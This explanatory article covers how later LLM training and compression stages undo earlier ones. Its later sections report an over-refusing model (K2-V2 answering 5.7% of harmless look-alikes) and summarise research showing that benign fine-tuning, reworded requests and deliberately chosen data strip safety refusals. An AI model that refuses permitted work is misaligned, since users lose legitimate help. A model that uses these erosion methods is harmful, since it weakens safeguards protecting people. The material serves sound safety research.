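# Conflicts Between Stages in Model Training and Compression: How Gains at One Stage Undo Another

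## What are the stages of a model pipeline, and when do they conflict?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers set these weights in a sequence of stages called a pipeline: pretraining on a huge body of text, further training that turns the model into an assistant and teaches it to refuse dangerous requests, and often compression, which reduces the computing resources needed to run it. The weights saved at any point in the pipeline are called a checkpoint. Each stage has its own goal and tests, so it can pass those tests while damaging something an earlier stage achieved. This damage is usually called interference.

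### One model, stage by stage

Most developers publish only the last checkpoint, so it is hard for outsiders to see what each stage did. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents an exception, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI with 7 billion (7B) or 32 billion (32B) weights. The models' data and intermediate checkpoints are all public.

Pretraining starts from random weights and updates all of them. It makes the true next token more probable by minimising the average of −log p(next token | preceding text). The 32B model was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code. A shorter "midtraining" run followed, rich in mathematics and programming, and then a run on long documents that taught the model to handle inputs of up to 65,000 tokens. All this took about 47 days, most of them on 1,024 high-end GPUs, which is why few organisations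 pretrain models. The team tested these checkpoints on mathematics, code and question answering, but not on refusal.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same kind of objective as pretraining but narrows the data to example requests with desired responses. It changes the weights much less than pretraining. For the Think version of the 32B model, which reasons at length before it answers, the team trained candidates with four learning rates in parallel, then tested them on its benchmark suite and on informal "vibe-test" questions before choosing.

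The team next used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse, measured against the starting checkpoint. For the Think models, the better response came from a 32B Qwen model and the worse from a 0.6B one. Plain SFT on the larger Qwen model's answers made Olmo worse by this point, but training on the contrast between good and bad answers still improved it.

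In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for each. Olmo's version samples a group of answers to each prompt and gives each answer an advantage equal to its reward minus the group's average. Answers above average become more probable. If every answer in the group fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The Olmo team also dropped the penalty that some recipes use to keep a model close to its starting point. Rewards came partly from programs that check a result and partly from a judging model. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on another open family, describes rewards that come only from checking or running the output. Its RL starts directly from SFT checkpoints, so the order of stages varies between teams.

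Olmo's pipeline has no separate stage for safety training. Ettinger and colleagues included safety prompts in the SFT and DPO data, pairing harmful requests with refusals and harmless look-alikes with helpful answers. By their counts, these prompts make up about 4% of the SFT set for the Think models and 6% of the DPO set. The RL prompts for those models cover mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat. Other developers run safety training as a separate, late stage. In both cases, the original developer normally does the safety training and testing.

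After release, a customer might fine-tune the model on a few thousand of its own support conversations, usually with SFT, changing either all the weights or a small set of added ones called an adapter. The customer checks whether the model does the job the customer needs. Somebody then quantizes the fine-tuned model to fit on cheaper hardware and compares its general accuracy with that of the original.

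### Quantization, pruning and distillation

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. At 16 bits, 32 billion weights fill about 64 gigabytes; at 4 bits they fill about 16, plus a little overhead. Four bits can express only 16 values, so quantization splits the weights into small groups, gives each group its own scale and rounds every weight to the nearest value on that scale (the formula comes later, with unlearning). Post-training quantization (PTQ) does this to a finished model, often using a small sample of text to show which weights matter most. Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding during training so that the model adapts to it. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) tests post-training methods at 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits, a range that goes from almost no damage to enough to ruin the model.

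Pruning removes weights. The mildest form sets individual weights to zero. Wanda, for example, multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of the signal that passes through it, then zeroes the weights with the lowest products. Kolbeinsson and colleagues pruned between 25% and 75% of the weights this way. Scattered zeros save time only on hardware and software that can skip them. Removing whole layers or attention heads saves time on any system but reduces accuracy more.

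Distillation trains a student model, often a smaller one, to match the outputs of a teacher model. The student can learn from text the teacher wrote or, in on-policy distillation, from the teacher's corrections to text the student wrote. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats that distinction as more basic than the choice of loss function. Quantization and pruning start from the finished model's weights, including any changes made by safety training, whereas a student has its own weights. If the distillation prompts are all mathematics problems, nothing in the training directly teaches the student when its teacher would refuse.

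### How researchers measure safety

Nearly all the evidence on these conflicts measures safety as refusal, which leaves out deception, bias and most of what might go wrong when a model acts on its own. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The attack success rate is the share that it fulfils, and test sets for it often disguise the requests, for instance as fiction or role-play. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, found that one 1.5B Qwen model complied with 13.1% of harmful requests as originally written and with 91.5% when they were reworded in the most effective of twenty ways.

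Ettinger and colleagues compute refusal accuracy as one minus the attack success rate, which counts a response as a refusal even if it neither refuses nor complies. In the audit by Latif and colleagues, VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, reached a final answer on only 63.8% of the prompts in one benchmark. Of those answers, 18.3% were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would lower the unsafe rate to 11.7% without any additional refusals. The same mistake is easy to make with badly compressed models, since a model that produces gibberish fulfils no harmful requests.

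A model can also score well on safety tests by refusing everything, so careful studies add harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer process. K2-V2, a 70B model that Ettinger and colleagues tested for comparison, had the highest safety average of the group, even though it answered only 5.7% of the harmless prompts in the WildJailbreak test while refusing 99.6% of the harmful ones.

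Someone must label each response as a refusal or not. Human readers are the natural standard, but they are slow and expensive, and a study of many checkpoints produces tens of thousands of responses, so most studies use a model as judge. The Olmo team relied mainly on WildGuard, a classifier built for the purpose. Latif and colleagues used a general model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and warn that absolute refusal rates from different judges are not interchangeable. Comparing two checkpoints is meaningful only if the judge, prompts and sampling settings stay the same.

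The Olmo scores show why one number is not enough. These are the results for the 32B Instruct model, the version that answers without long reasoning, in percent:

| Measure | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems solved (MATH) | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| Safe responses to harmful requests (HarmBench) | 90.5 | 93.9 | 96.0 |
| Disguised harmful requests refused (WildJailbreak) | 83.5 | 51.5 | 60.5 |
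| Harmless look-alikes answered (WildJailbreak) | 86.9 | 99.6 | 98.8 |
| Average over all safety tests | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

DPO made the model much better at mathematics and less prone to needless refusal, but it also reduced the model's refusals of disguised requests by about 38%. The model refused more direct requests as often as before or more often, so most of this drop is not visible in the average refusal rate.

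### What counts as a conflict

Kolbeinsson and colleagues devised a notation for changes made to a model after pretraining, and it serves for the whole pipeline. Write f for a model and A for a stage, so that A(f) is the model that comes out of the stage. A second stage B then gives B(A(f)), also written B∘A(f), which reads from right to left: A first, then B. Each stage has a measure of its own success, κ, between 0 and 1, with higher values better. Stage B interferes with stage A when

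κ_A(B(A(f))) < κ_A(A(f)),

that is, when A's own measure falls after B. The gap between the two sides is the size of the interference. With SFT as A, DPO as B and refusal on WildJailbreak as κ_A, the table gives 0.835 − 0.515 = 0.32. Swapping the stages gives A∘B(f), and the difference between the two orders is order sensitivity, which has its own metrics and its own section below.

The gap has to be larger than the noise between runs. In the Olmo evaluation, repeated runs of one checkpoint differ by about 0.25 points on MATH but by 1.5 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, so a one-point loss on GPQA is within the noise. The result also depends on the choice of κ_A. For the 7B Instruct model, the Olmo team's safety average rose slightly with DPO, from 89.5 to 89.9. Latif and colleagues audited the same checkpoints with different prompts and a different judge, and found that DPO raised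 the rate of unsafe answers. On SORRY-Bench, one of their two benchmarks, that rate fell from 39.0% for the pretrained model to 3.0% after SFT, then rose to 3.9% by the end of the pipeline, so most of the safety gain survived.

Three different situations go under the name of conflict, and they call for different remedies.

**B damages A.** This is the case described by the inequality above. Zhao and colleagues call the loss "stage-transition attrition", and *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes all training after pretraining as a chain in which each round may erode the results of earlier ones. The loss can also affect abilities unrelated to safety. When the Olmo team trained its 7B model on long documents, the model's mathematics score fell from 59.8 to 54.4. The size of the loss depends on the data mix. In a trial run, a mix with two-thirds long documents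 lowered the score on a set of general benchmarks by 2.5 points, while a mix with one-third lowered it by 0.8.

**A makes B harder.** B ends up with a worse result than it would have had without A (κ_B(B(A(f))) < κ_B(B(f))). Kolbeinsson and colleagues found that methods for correcting single facts in a model work less well if the model is already heavily compressed. An earlier stage can also help a later one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, describes a model whose search queries were all malformed, so every attempt failed and the reward stayed flat. A short round of SFT on a few hundred good examples gave RL something to reinforce. Hou and colleagues frame the underlying tension as stability against plasticity, since weights that resist change preserve the effects of A but make B harder.

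**No model of that size could satisfy both goals.** If the developer needs κ_A of at least a and κ_B of at least b, the conflict is one of capacity when no setting of the available weights reaches both. Reordering the stages or repairing the model will not help. Such a conflict is very hard to prove, because another recipe might work where one failed, but a single model of the same size that meets both goals disproves it. After DPO, the 7B Olmo 3 Instruct model refused 72.5% of the disguised harmful requests and answered 96.4% of the harmless ones. Its predecessor of the same size, OLMo 2, scored 76.8% and 96.8%, so size alone did not force the lower refusal score. But OLMo 2 solved only 30.1% of the MATH problems, against 79.6% for the newer model, and these figures don't show whether a 7B model can do well on all three measures.

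### Who runs which stage

A developer that ran every stage could measure κ_A after each one and return to an earlier stage when it fell. With open models, however, the stages are split among different parties. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and found a new layer of intermediaries who quantize, fine-tune and repackage models that others have trained. One of them, lmstudio-community, accounted for 16.4% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, compared with 9.6% for the developer DeepSeek. Intermediaries remain prominent in a 2026 Hugging Face report, quoted by Constellation Research, which ranks Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized and fine-tuning-ready builds, as the third-largest source of derivative models on the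 site.

So the safety scores that a developer publishes may describe a checkpoint that many users never run. The intermediary has the weights but often lacks the developer's safety tests and training data, and has its own reasons to check speed, memory and general accuracy instead. Across 417 combinations of compression, fact editing and unlearning, Kolbeinsson and colleagues found that general benchmark scores were a poor guide to whether one change had undone another. The developer has the safety tests but cannot run them on every version that others make, so interference at this handover can go unnoticed.

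## Why does a later training stage undo an earlier one?

Each stage changes the weights to lower its own loss, which measures how far the model is from that stage's goal. The new loss doesn't keep the weights at values that suited the old goal unless developers mix examples from the earlier stage into the new data. This effect can occur even in a model with only two weights.

### Two weights, two stages

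The two weights, x and y, both start at 0. Stage A minimises the loss (x + y − 2)², which is zero whenever the weights add up to 2. Gradient descent, the basic training method, moves the weights step by step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Because x and y affect A's loss equally, they rise together and stop at (1, 1). Stage B then minimises (x − 2)², which does not depend on y, so y stays at 1 while x rises to 2. B's loss is now 0, but the weights add up to 3, so A's loss has risen from 0 to 1.

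Both stages have zero loss at (2, 0). Training on A first missed this point because A has a whole line of solutions and training stopped at the one nearest the start, and nothing in B's loss pushes y back down. Training on B first reaches it, because B moves x to 2 and leaves y at 0, where A's loss is already zero.

Now let stage A minimise x² and stage B minimise (x − 2)². A's loss is zero only at x = 0 and B's only at x = 2, so no point satisfies both, and the stage that runs last determines the result. The best compromise is x = 1, where each loss is 1. This is a conflict of capacity. A real model usually has many ways to do each task, so a shared solution like (2, 0) often seems plausible, but nobody can find it by inspection.

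### Estimating the damage

A real model's loss has no such simple formula, but close to A's solution a standard approximation works. Write θ for the weights at the end of stage A and δ for the change that stage B makes to them. Then

L_A(θ + δ) ≈ L_A(θ) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where g is the slope of A's loss at θ, and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves in every direction. At a minimum the slope is zero, so the damage to A is about ½ δᵀHδ.

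In the two-weight example, every entry of H is 2 and B's change is δ = (1, 0), so the formula gives 1, which matches the damage. A longer step, (1, −1), would have kept the sum of the weights at 2 and done no damage to A. If B had taken the equally long step (1, 1), the damage would have been 4. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) write the estimate as the product of half the squared length of δ and the curvature of A's loss along δ. A change along a flat direction therefore does no damage, however long it is, while in any other direction doubling the length of the change quadruples the damage.

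The damage B does depends on how A's loss curves along B's step, so the angle between the two updates is not enough to predict it. The usual measure of that angle is the cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. In the example, A moved the weights along (1, 1) and B along (1, 0), a cosine of 0.71, so B went largely the same way as A and still did damage. A perpendicular step can also do damage. If A's loss is (x − 1)² + y², training moves the weights from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and a later step of 1 along y raises the loss by 1 although it is perpendicular to A's update. The studies of post-training below measure lengths and angles, which take much less computation than curvature but are only part of what the formula needs.

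Watts and colleagues tested the formula on models with 60 million weights. They fine-tuned the models on code and compared ½ δᵀHδ, calculated from the actual change in weights, with the measured rise in pretraining loss. The estimate was usually too high. It was close when the fine-tuning learning rate (the size of each training step) was small, and became less accurate with larger rates and longer pretraining. So the formula is better as a rough upper bound on the damage than as a prediction.

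### One model, four skills

The most detailed record of stages overwriting one another comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACLArena*. They took an 8B Qwen base model and trained it in turn on mathematics, on answering questions with a search engine, on customer service for an online shop, and on following precise instructions. The mathematics and instruction stages used only RL. The search and e-commerce stages began with SFT, to teach the format for calling tools, and continued with RL. These are the scores, in percent, after each stage:

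| Test | Base model | Mathematics | Search | E-commerce | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 6.46 | 25.83 | 23.33 | 6.04 | 10.21 |
| Natural Questions (search) | 13.3 | 22.0 | 45.2 | 14.6 | 33.5 |
| Questions needing several searches | 11.1 | 22.8 | 37.4 | 9.4 | 25.0 |
| τ³-Bench retail (e-commerce) | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 34.0 | 29.6 |
| IF-Eval (instruction following) | 46.0 | 43.3 | 39.8 | 41.3 | 84.8 |

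Mathematics training improved the model's search performance before it had seen any search data, and search training did little harm to its mathematics. The e-commerce stage then erased nearly all of these gains. The team trained a separate model on e-commerce alone, straight from the base model, and it scored 6.25 on AIME. The model that had gone through all three stages did no better on that test.

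The last stage recovered some of the losses without any mathematics or search data. The search score more than doubled, but much of that gain may be a general benefit of instruction training rather than a sign that the search skill had survived, since a model trained from the base on instructions alone reached 26.4 on the same test. The small recovery in mathematics is harder to explain this way, because instruction training alone reduced the base model's AIME score to zero, so some of the mathematics training had probably survived.

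Wang and colleagues compared the directions of the weight changes to see how the stages interacted. The updates from each skill's own RL were almost exactly perpendicular to one another, with cosines between −0.004 and 0.004. The mathematics update had a cosine of about 0.08 with the total change from the base model to the end of the pipeline. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that later stages rotated the total change almost entirely away from the mathematics direction.

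A simpler reading is that the later stages added much larger changes on top of the mathematics update without reversing it, and the loss on mathematics problems happened to curve steeply along some of those changes. If the later updates are perpendicular to the mathematics update, the final weights still contain that update in full, and a cosine of 0.08 means only that the total change is about twelve times as long as the mathematics update.

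The team also looked at where in a text the model's predictions changed. They had every later checkpoint predict the mathematics checkpoint's solutions one token at a time, and counted how often the later checkpoint's first choice matched the mathematics checkpoint's. On the AIME solutions, the mathematics checkpoint had been fairly sure of its next token at 95.2% of positions, and the final model agreed with it at 99.7% of those. At the remaining 4.8%, where the mathematics checkpoint had been uncertain, agreement fell to 66.8%. These uncertain positions account for about five-sixths of all the changed predictions.

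Part of this pattern is inevitable, because a small change in probabilities can flip a close choice but not a lopsided one. The damage also evidently depended more on which choices changed than on how many. The search stage changed the first choice at 26% of the uncertain positions and lowered the AIME score by 2.5 points. The e-commerce stage brought the total to 33% and lowered the score by another 17 points. The agreement rates cannot identify which changes caused the damage.

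These results all come from one model and one order of stages. The separately trained models also improved on their own task and often got worse on others, which is some evidence that the order is not the whole cause.

### Does SFT overwrite RL?

The other half of the formula is the size of the update, which differs a lot between kinds of training. In *ACLArena*, SFT typically changed the weights three to seven times as much as RL did. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) had reported the same imbalance a year earlier in *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*. When they ran SFT and RL with the same learning rate and the same amount of data, SFT moved the weights much further in every layer. They hypothesize that SFT overwrites what RL learned when it comes after RL, which would explain why the usual order, SFT and then RL, works better.

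They also tested how much of each update a model needs by randomly cancelling half of the weight changes after training. The RL model's average on six reasoning tests fell from 35.5 to 29.9, while the SFT model's fell only from 29.3 to 28.4. Cancelling a tenth of the SFT changes even improved the score slightly. Dropping half of each gradient during training gave a similar result, with a final gap of 4.2 points for RL and 0.7 for SFT. So the RL update is small and the model needs most of it, while much of the SFT update is redundant. This makes RL's gains easy to damage and suggests that SFT could change fewer weights without losing much.

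These measurements fit the hypothesis but do not prove it. Yuan and colleagues say that the result might reverse if RL made the larger updates. The token data in *ACLArena* supports their hypothesis, since nearly all the change in predictions came with SFT. At the uncertain positions in the AIME solutions, agreement with the mathematics checkpoint was 73.8% after the search stage's SFT and still 73.8% after its RL. It fell to 67.2% after the e-commerce SFT and stayed there after the RL that followed.

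The scores are less consistent. The search stage and the e-commerce stage both included SFT, yet one barely affected mathematics performance and the other ruined it. The model that lost its entire AIME score to instruction training had gone through RL only. Larger updates raise the risk of damage, but as the formula allows, a large update can be nearly harmless and a small one can do great damage.

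### When the earlier training survives

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, held the method constant and varied the goals. They trained an 8B Llama model with DPO on one preference, then trained the result on another. They used four pairs of preferences from four public datasets and ran each pair in both orders. All training was done through an adapter with about 1% as many weights as the model. Each test item is a prompt with a better and a worse response. Accuracy is the share of items on which the trained model favours the better response more strongly than the original model did, so 50% means no net change.

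The last column of this table comes from training in the opposite order. It gives the accuracy on the first goal for a model trained only on the second.

| First goal, then second | First goal, after its own training | First goal, after both stages | First goal, after training on the second alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, then helpful (HH-RLHF) | 67.0 | 61.4 | 41.1 |
| Helpful, then harmless (HH-RLHF) | 66.1 | 55.4 | 38.1 |
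| Verbose, then coherent (HelpSteer2) | 86.1 | 80.1 | 45.3 |
| Coherent, then verbose (HelpSteer2) | 66.0 | 57.0 | 51.2 |
| Harmless, then helpful (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 95.6 | 95.9 | 73.5 |
| Helpful, then harmless (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 67.3 | 57.4 | 51.4 |
| Follows instructions, then honest (UltraFeedback) | 85.1 | 87.8 | 85.8 |
| Honest, then follows instructions (UltraFeedback) | 82.4 | 84.1 | 84.3 |

Performance on the first goal fell in five of the eight runs, stayed level in one and improved in two. Even the worst cases stayed above 50%, so none resembles the e-commerce collapse. The data matters a great deal. For example, helpfulness training reduced harmlessness on one dataset but not on another, where the signal for harmlessness was far stronger to begin with.

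As the last column shows, performance on the first goal held up through both stages in every run where training on the second goal alone also improved the first substantially. Where that training had little effect on the first goal or made it worse, scores on the first goal fell by 5.6 to 10.7 points. A developer could run this check before committing to a sequence. But the pattern comes from only eight runs on one model, and it fails in *ACLArena*, where e-commerce training slightly improved search on its own but destroyed the search skill when it came second.

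Individual preferences also changed in ways that the averages don't show. In the run where harmlessness stayed level, about 72% of individual preferences grew stronger. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on HH-RLHF, the preferences that had been strongest weakened the most, whereas on UltraFeedback they strengthened the most.

Bhandari and colleagues then tested whether the two goals directly opposed each other. During the second stage, they repeatedly computed each goal's gradient (the direction in which its loss rises fastest) and the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The average cosine ranged from −0.007 to +0.028 across runs, so the gradients were nearly perpendicular in every run. The second stage's overall change to the adapter was also perpendicular to the first stage's. They conclude that the two goals were not pushing the weights in opposite directions,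 and suggest that drift or the absence of the earlier data is a more likely cause.

That claim is slightly stronger than the measurements support. With 84 million trainable weights, two random directions would typically have a cosine of around 0.0001, so −0.007 is small but not obviously zero. Gradients computed from small batches of data are also noisy, and noise pulls a cosine towards zero even when the underlying directions disagree. The most negative value came from the run with the largest proportional loss of preference strength, helpful then harmless on HH-RLHF, but with only five to eight measurements per run, this could be chance. The safer conclusion is that the second stage didn't move the weights back along the path they had taken, which is also what *ACLArena* found. The curvature formula does not require such a reversal.

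The study's scores come from fixed pairs of responses, not from text the model wrote, so they measure the model's preferences rather than its behaviour. The next section covers the different tests needed to show whether a model still refuses harmful requests after further training.

### How pretraining can make later stages harder

The H in the damage formula depends on the weights that stage A produces, so an early stage can do well on its own tests and still leave a model that later changes can easily damage. The best-studied case is pretraining that goes on too long.

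In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a series of OLMo-1B pretraining checkpoints on the same instruction data. Before fine-tuning, checkpoints with more pretraining always performed better. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, by up to 3% on an instruction-following test and about 2% on science questions. It performed roughly as well as a checkpoint trained on half as much text. The team calls this effect catastrophic overtraining, though the losses were small. They did not see it in 7B Olmo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

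Those checkpoints came from a single run in which the learning rate fell as the token count rose, so either could have been the cause. To separate the two, the team pretrained much smaller models from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The more tokens a model had trained on, the more the same noise raised its loss. As the token count grew, the loss after adding noise first fell because the models were improving, then rose because their growing sensitivity to noise outweighed the improvement. With larger noise, the loss began to rise at a lower token count.

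Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate showed the same pattern. Choosing the best learning rate for each checkpoint sometimes helped, but long pretraining still led to a worse loss on general web text in four of six fine-tuning tasks, and to worse results on the task itself in two.

A simplified model in the same paper shows how this can happen. A small linear network learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². But later noise can disturb the weights that encode the feature, which adds at least 2dγ²σ to the loss, where d is the width of the network and γ is the size of the noise. Once the remaining features are weaker than 2dγ², learning another one raises the loss measured after the noise. The loss measured before the noise still falls, so the problem doesn't show up during pretraining.

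*EvoLM* (2025) found a similar limit with 1B models pretrained on 20 to 320 billion tokens. The benefits after SFT levelled off at around 80 to 160 tokens per weight, and scores on reasoning tasks outside the fine-tuning domain fell beyond 160 billion tokens. Overtraining also limited the gains from RL. OLMo-1B only began to get worse at around 2,500 tokens per weight, so no single stopping ratio applies to every model.

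Later work points to the learning rate as a large part of the cause. On a simple curved loss, ½λx², a training step with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηλ. If the curvature λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than before. A high learning rate therefore keeps the weights out of sharply curved regions. Most developers lower the rate towards the end of pretraining to improve the final loss, which also lets the weights settle in more sharply curved regions.

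Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) checked this on published checkpoints in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*. SmolLM3, a 3B model, trained at a constant learning rate for most of its pretraining before the rate dropped. Its sharpness (how strongly small random changes to the weights alter its predictions) stayed flat until the drop and then rose steeply. The amount of ability it lost in fine-tuning also jumped at that point. Rofin and colleagues note that this is a correlation. The drop in learning rate is also unlikely to be the full explanation, because Springer and colleagues' small models all ended at a rate of zero and still became more fragile when trained on more tokens. However, longer runs also spend more steps at low rates, so the effects of learning rate and token count are hard to separate.

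Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They pretrained 1B and 8B models under several learning-rate schedules, including one that never lowers the rate, and fine-tuned all of them on the same data. With that schedule, the 8B model averaged 0.8 points below the best alternative after pretraining but 1.1 points above it after fine-tuning. The 1B model went from 1.7 below to 0.3 above, and a 1B model trained on 2 trillion tokens went from 1.5 below to 0.7 above. The models trained with a falling rate had ended up in regions of the loss surface two to three times as sharp. The gains are modest, but the reversal appeared in every setting they tried.

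If curvature makes a model fragile, reducing it directly should help, whatever the schedule. Watts and colleagues tried this with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that takes a small step uphill from the current weights, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This steers training away from points where small changes to the weights would raise the loss sharply. In one experiment with 60-million-weight models, fine-tuning on code raised the pretraining loss by 0.5 after ordinary training but by only 0.1 after sharpness-aware training, and both models learned the code equally well. The advantage persisted when they compared models with the same pretraining loss, so it did not come merely from slower training. This study shares authors with the original overtraining study, which makes the separate results from Rofin's and Yano's teams more valuable.

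The method roughly doubles the computation in each step, so for a 1B Olmo model the team used it only in a final run of 50 billion tokens. The resulting model scored 42.9 on general benchmarks, compared with 43.2 for a model trained with the standard recipe. It lost 31% less of its general ability than the standard model after fine-tuning on mathematics, and 40% less after 4-bit quantization. It showed no advantage after training on music data, and the team doesn't know why.

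An easier precaution is to lower the learning rate during fine-tuning. In four 1B models, Rofin and colleagues found that a lower rate preserved more general ability even when the models fitted the new data equally well. They recommend the lowest rate at which the model still learns the task. Springer and colleagues' results show that this advice has a limit, because some tasks need a higher rate to be learned well. All of these experiments on pretraining measured general ability, and none tested whether a flatter base model would also keep more of its refusals.

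## What happens when capability training and safety training follow one another?

Customers often fine-tune a model that has already had safety training, which can make it fulfil harmful requests that it used to refuse. Developers of reasoning models often do safety training last, and this can make the models worse at solving problems.

### Harmless fine-tuning after safety training

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a 7B Llama 2 chat model on Alpaca and Dolly, two public sets of ordinary instructions with answers. Both models then gave more harmful responses, although the training data contained nothing harmful.

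More recent models behave the same way. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained an 8B Llama 3.1 model and a 7B Qwen2.5 model on either 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples. With 100 examples and all weights trainable, this took only 25 updates. The team measured the attack success rate on HEx-PHI, a set of plainly harmful requests, and general knowledge on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. All figures are percentages:

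| Model and weights trained | Attack success: before | After 100 | After 5,000 | MMLU: before | After 100 | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all weights | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 68.6 | 55.0 | 28.0 |
| Llama, adapter only | 6.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 | 68.6 | 68.2 | 65.3 |
| Qwen, all weights | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 74.3 | 69.7 | 50.6 |
| Qwen, adapter only | 7.3 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 74.3 | 74.2 | 71.7 |

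Guo and colleagues conclude that safety is much more fragile than general ability. The Qwen results after 100 examples fit that conclusion well, but the Llama results fit it less well because Llama lost 13.6 points on MMLU after 100 examples and scored close to chance after 5,000. Llama probably lost some of its refusals because an aggressive update damaged many abilities at once. Training only an adapter avoided nearly all the harm at 100 examples, but Llama's refusals still declined with more data.

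The size of the safety loss is hard to measure precisely. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained adapters for 4-bit copies of a 1B Llama model and a 7B Mistral model on about 14,600 examples from Alpaca or Dolly. They repeated every run with five random seeds and tested 150 checkpoints on 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning on the original answers always raised the share of requests that the model fulfilled, but the size of the increase varied. After four passes through Dolly, the Llama model fulfilled 73% with one seed and 82% with another. Repeated tests of a single checkpoint also gave different results, and they varied more after fine-tuning than before. A nine-point spread is too small to explain a jump from 6% to 75%, but it is as large as many of the differences between competing defences. The paper describes both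 models as instruction-tuned but links to the base versions, which would have refused fewer requests before fine-tuning.

The content of the training data matters more than the seed. When Fraser and colleagues replaced the original answers with ones written by the Llama model they were training, harm rose far less, and one pass through the model's own answers to the Dolly questions made it safer. The questions, the amount of data and the training method stayed the same, so the damage came mainly from how the original answers differed from the model's own.

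Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, found an even larger effect of data choice in models that take spoken requests. When they fine-tuned one such model, Kimi-Audio, on a random quarter of a harmless question set, its rate of harmful responses rose from 4.6% to 5.4%. Using the quarter whose wording was closest to harmful requests instead raised the rate to 87.1%. In another model, training on the samples that sounded most like harmful ones lowered the rate from 7.7% to 2.9%. The 87.1% figure is therefore a worst case, which the team found by deliberately selecting the data.

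Capability training does not always weaken refusal. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on long worked solutions in mathematics, code and general reasoning. The harmful response rate on HEx-PHI rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in a 3B Qwen2.5 model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7B version. It fell slightly from 7.0% in two runs with the 14B version, and from 12.7% to 5.0% in a 4B Gemma model. The training recipes differed between models, so they could also explain the different results, as could size and model family.

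### Why refusal is so easy to lose

One possible explanation is that some harmless examples push the weights directly against the earlier safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by ranking Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients matched the gradient from harmful training data. Training on the 100 examples with the weakest match still raised Llama's attack success rate to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. Choosing weakly matched examples therefore helps, but about two-thirds of the damage remains. This agrees with the curvature formula in the previous section, which shows that an update can do harm without reversing an earlier one.

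In 2024, Qi and colleagues argued that safety training changes little beyond the first few tokens of a reply. If a model has mainly learned to begin with an apology, then fine-tuning on answers that never begin that way could remove the refusal without changing anything else. Guo and colleagues tested this on Llama models whose safety had been damaged by harmless fine-tuning, forcing them to start each reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". Attack success fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in a model that had received 10,000 extra safety examples before the fine-tuning, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in one that had received only 256, so a good part of the second model's damage went beyond the opening words. One weakness of the test is that ordinary text tends to continue an apology with a refusal, so a model with no safety training might respond to the phrase in much the same way.

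**Elasticity.** Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, blame the difference in the amounts of data. They treat a language model as a compressor of its training text, since good prediction and good compression are mathematically equivalent. Suppose a model learns from a huge pretraining set D₁, a small alignment set D₂ and an even smaller new set D₃. Let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how poorly the model fits the first two sets, and let l = |D₃|/|D₂|. Under certain assumptions about how the data is distributed, Ji and colleagues prove that

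dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl), with k = |D₁|/|D₂|.

As the new data grows, the model's fit to the alignment data worsens about k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data, where k is the ratio of the pretraining set's size to the alignment set's. If the pretraining set is 10,000 times as large, the fit to the alignment data worsens on the order of 10,000 times as fast. The team compares this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

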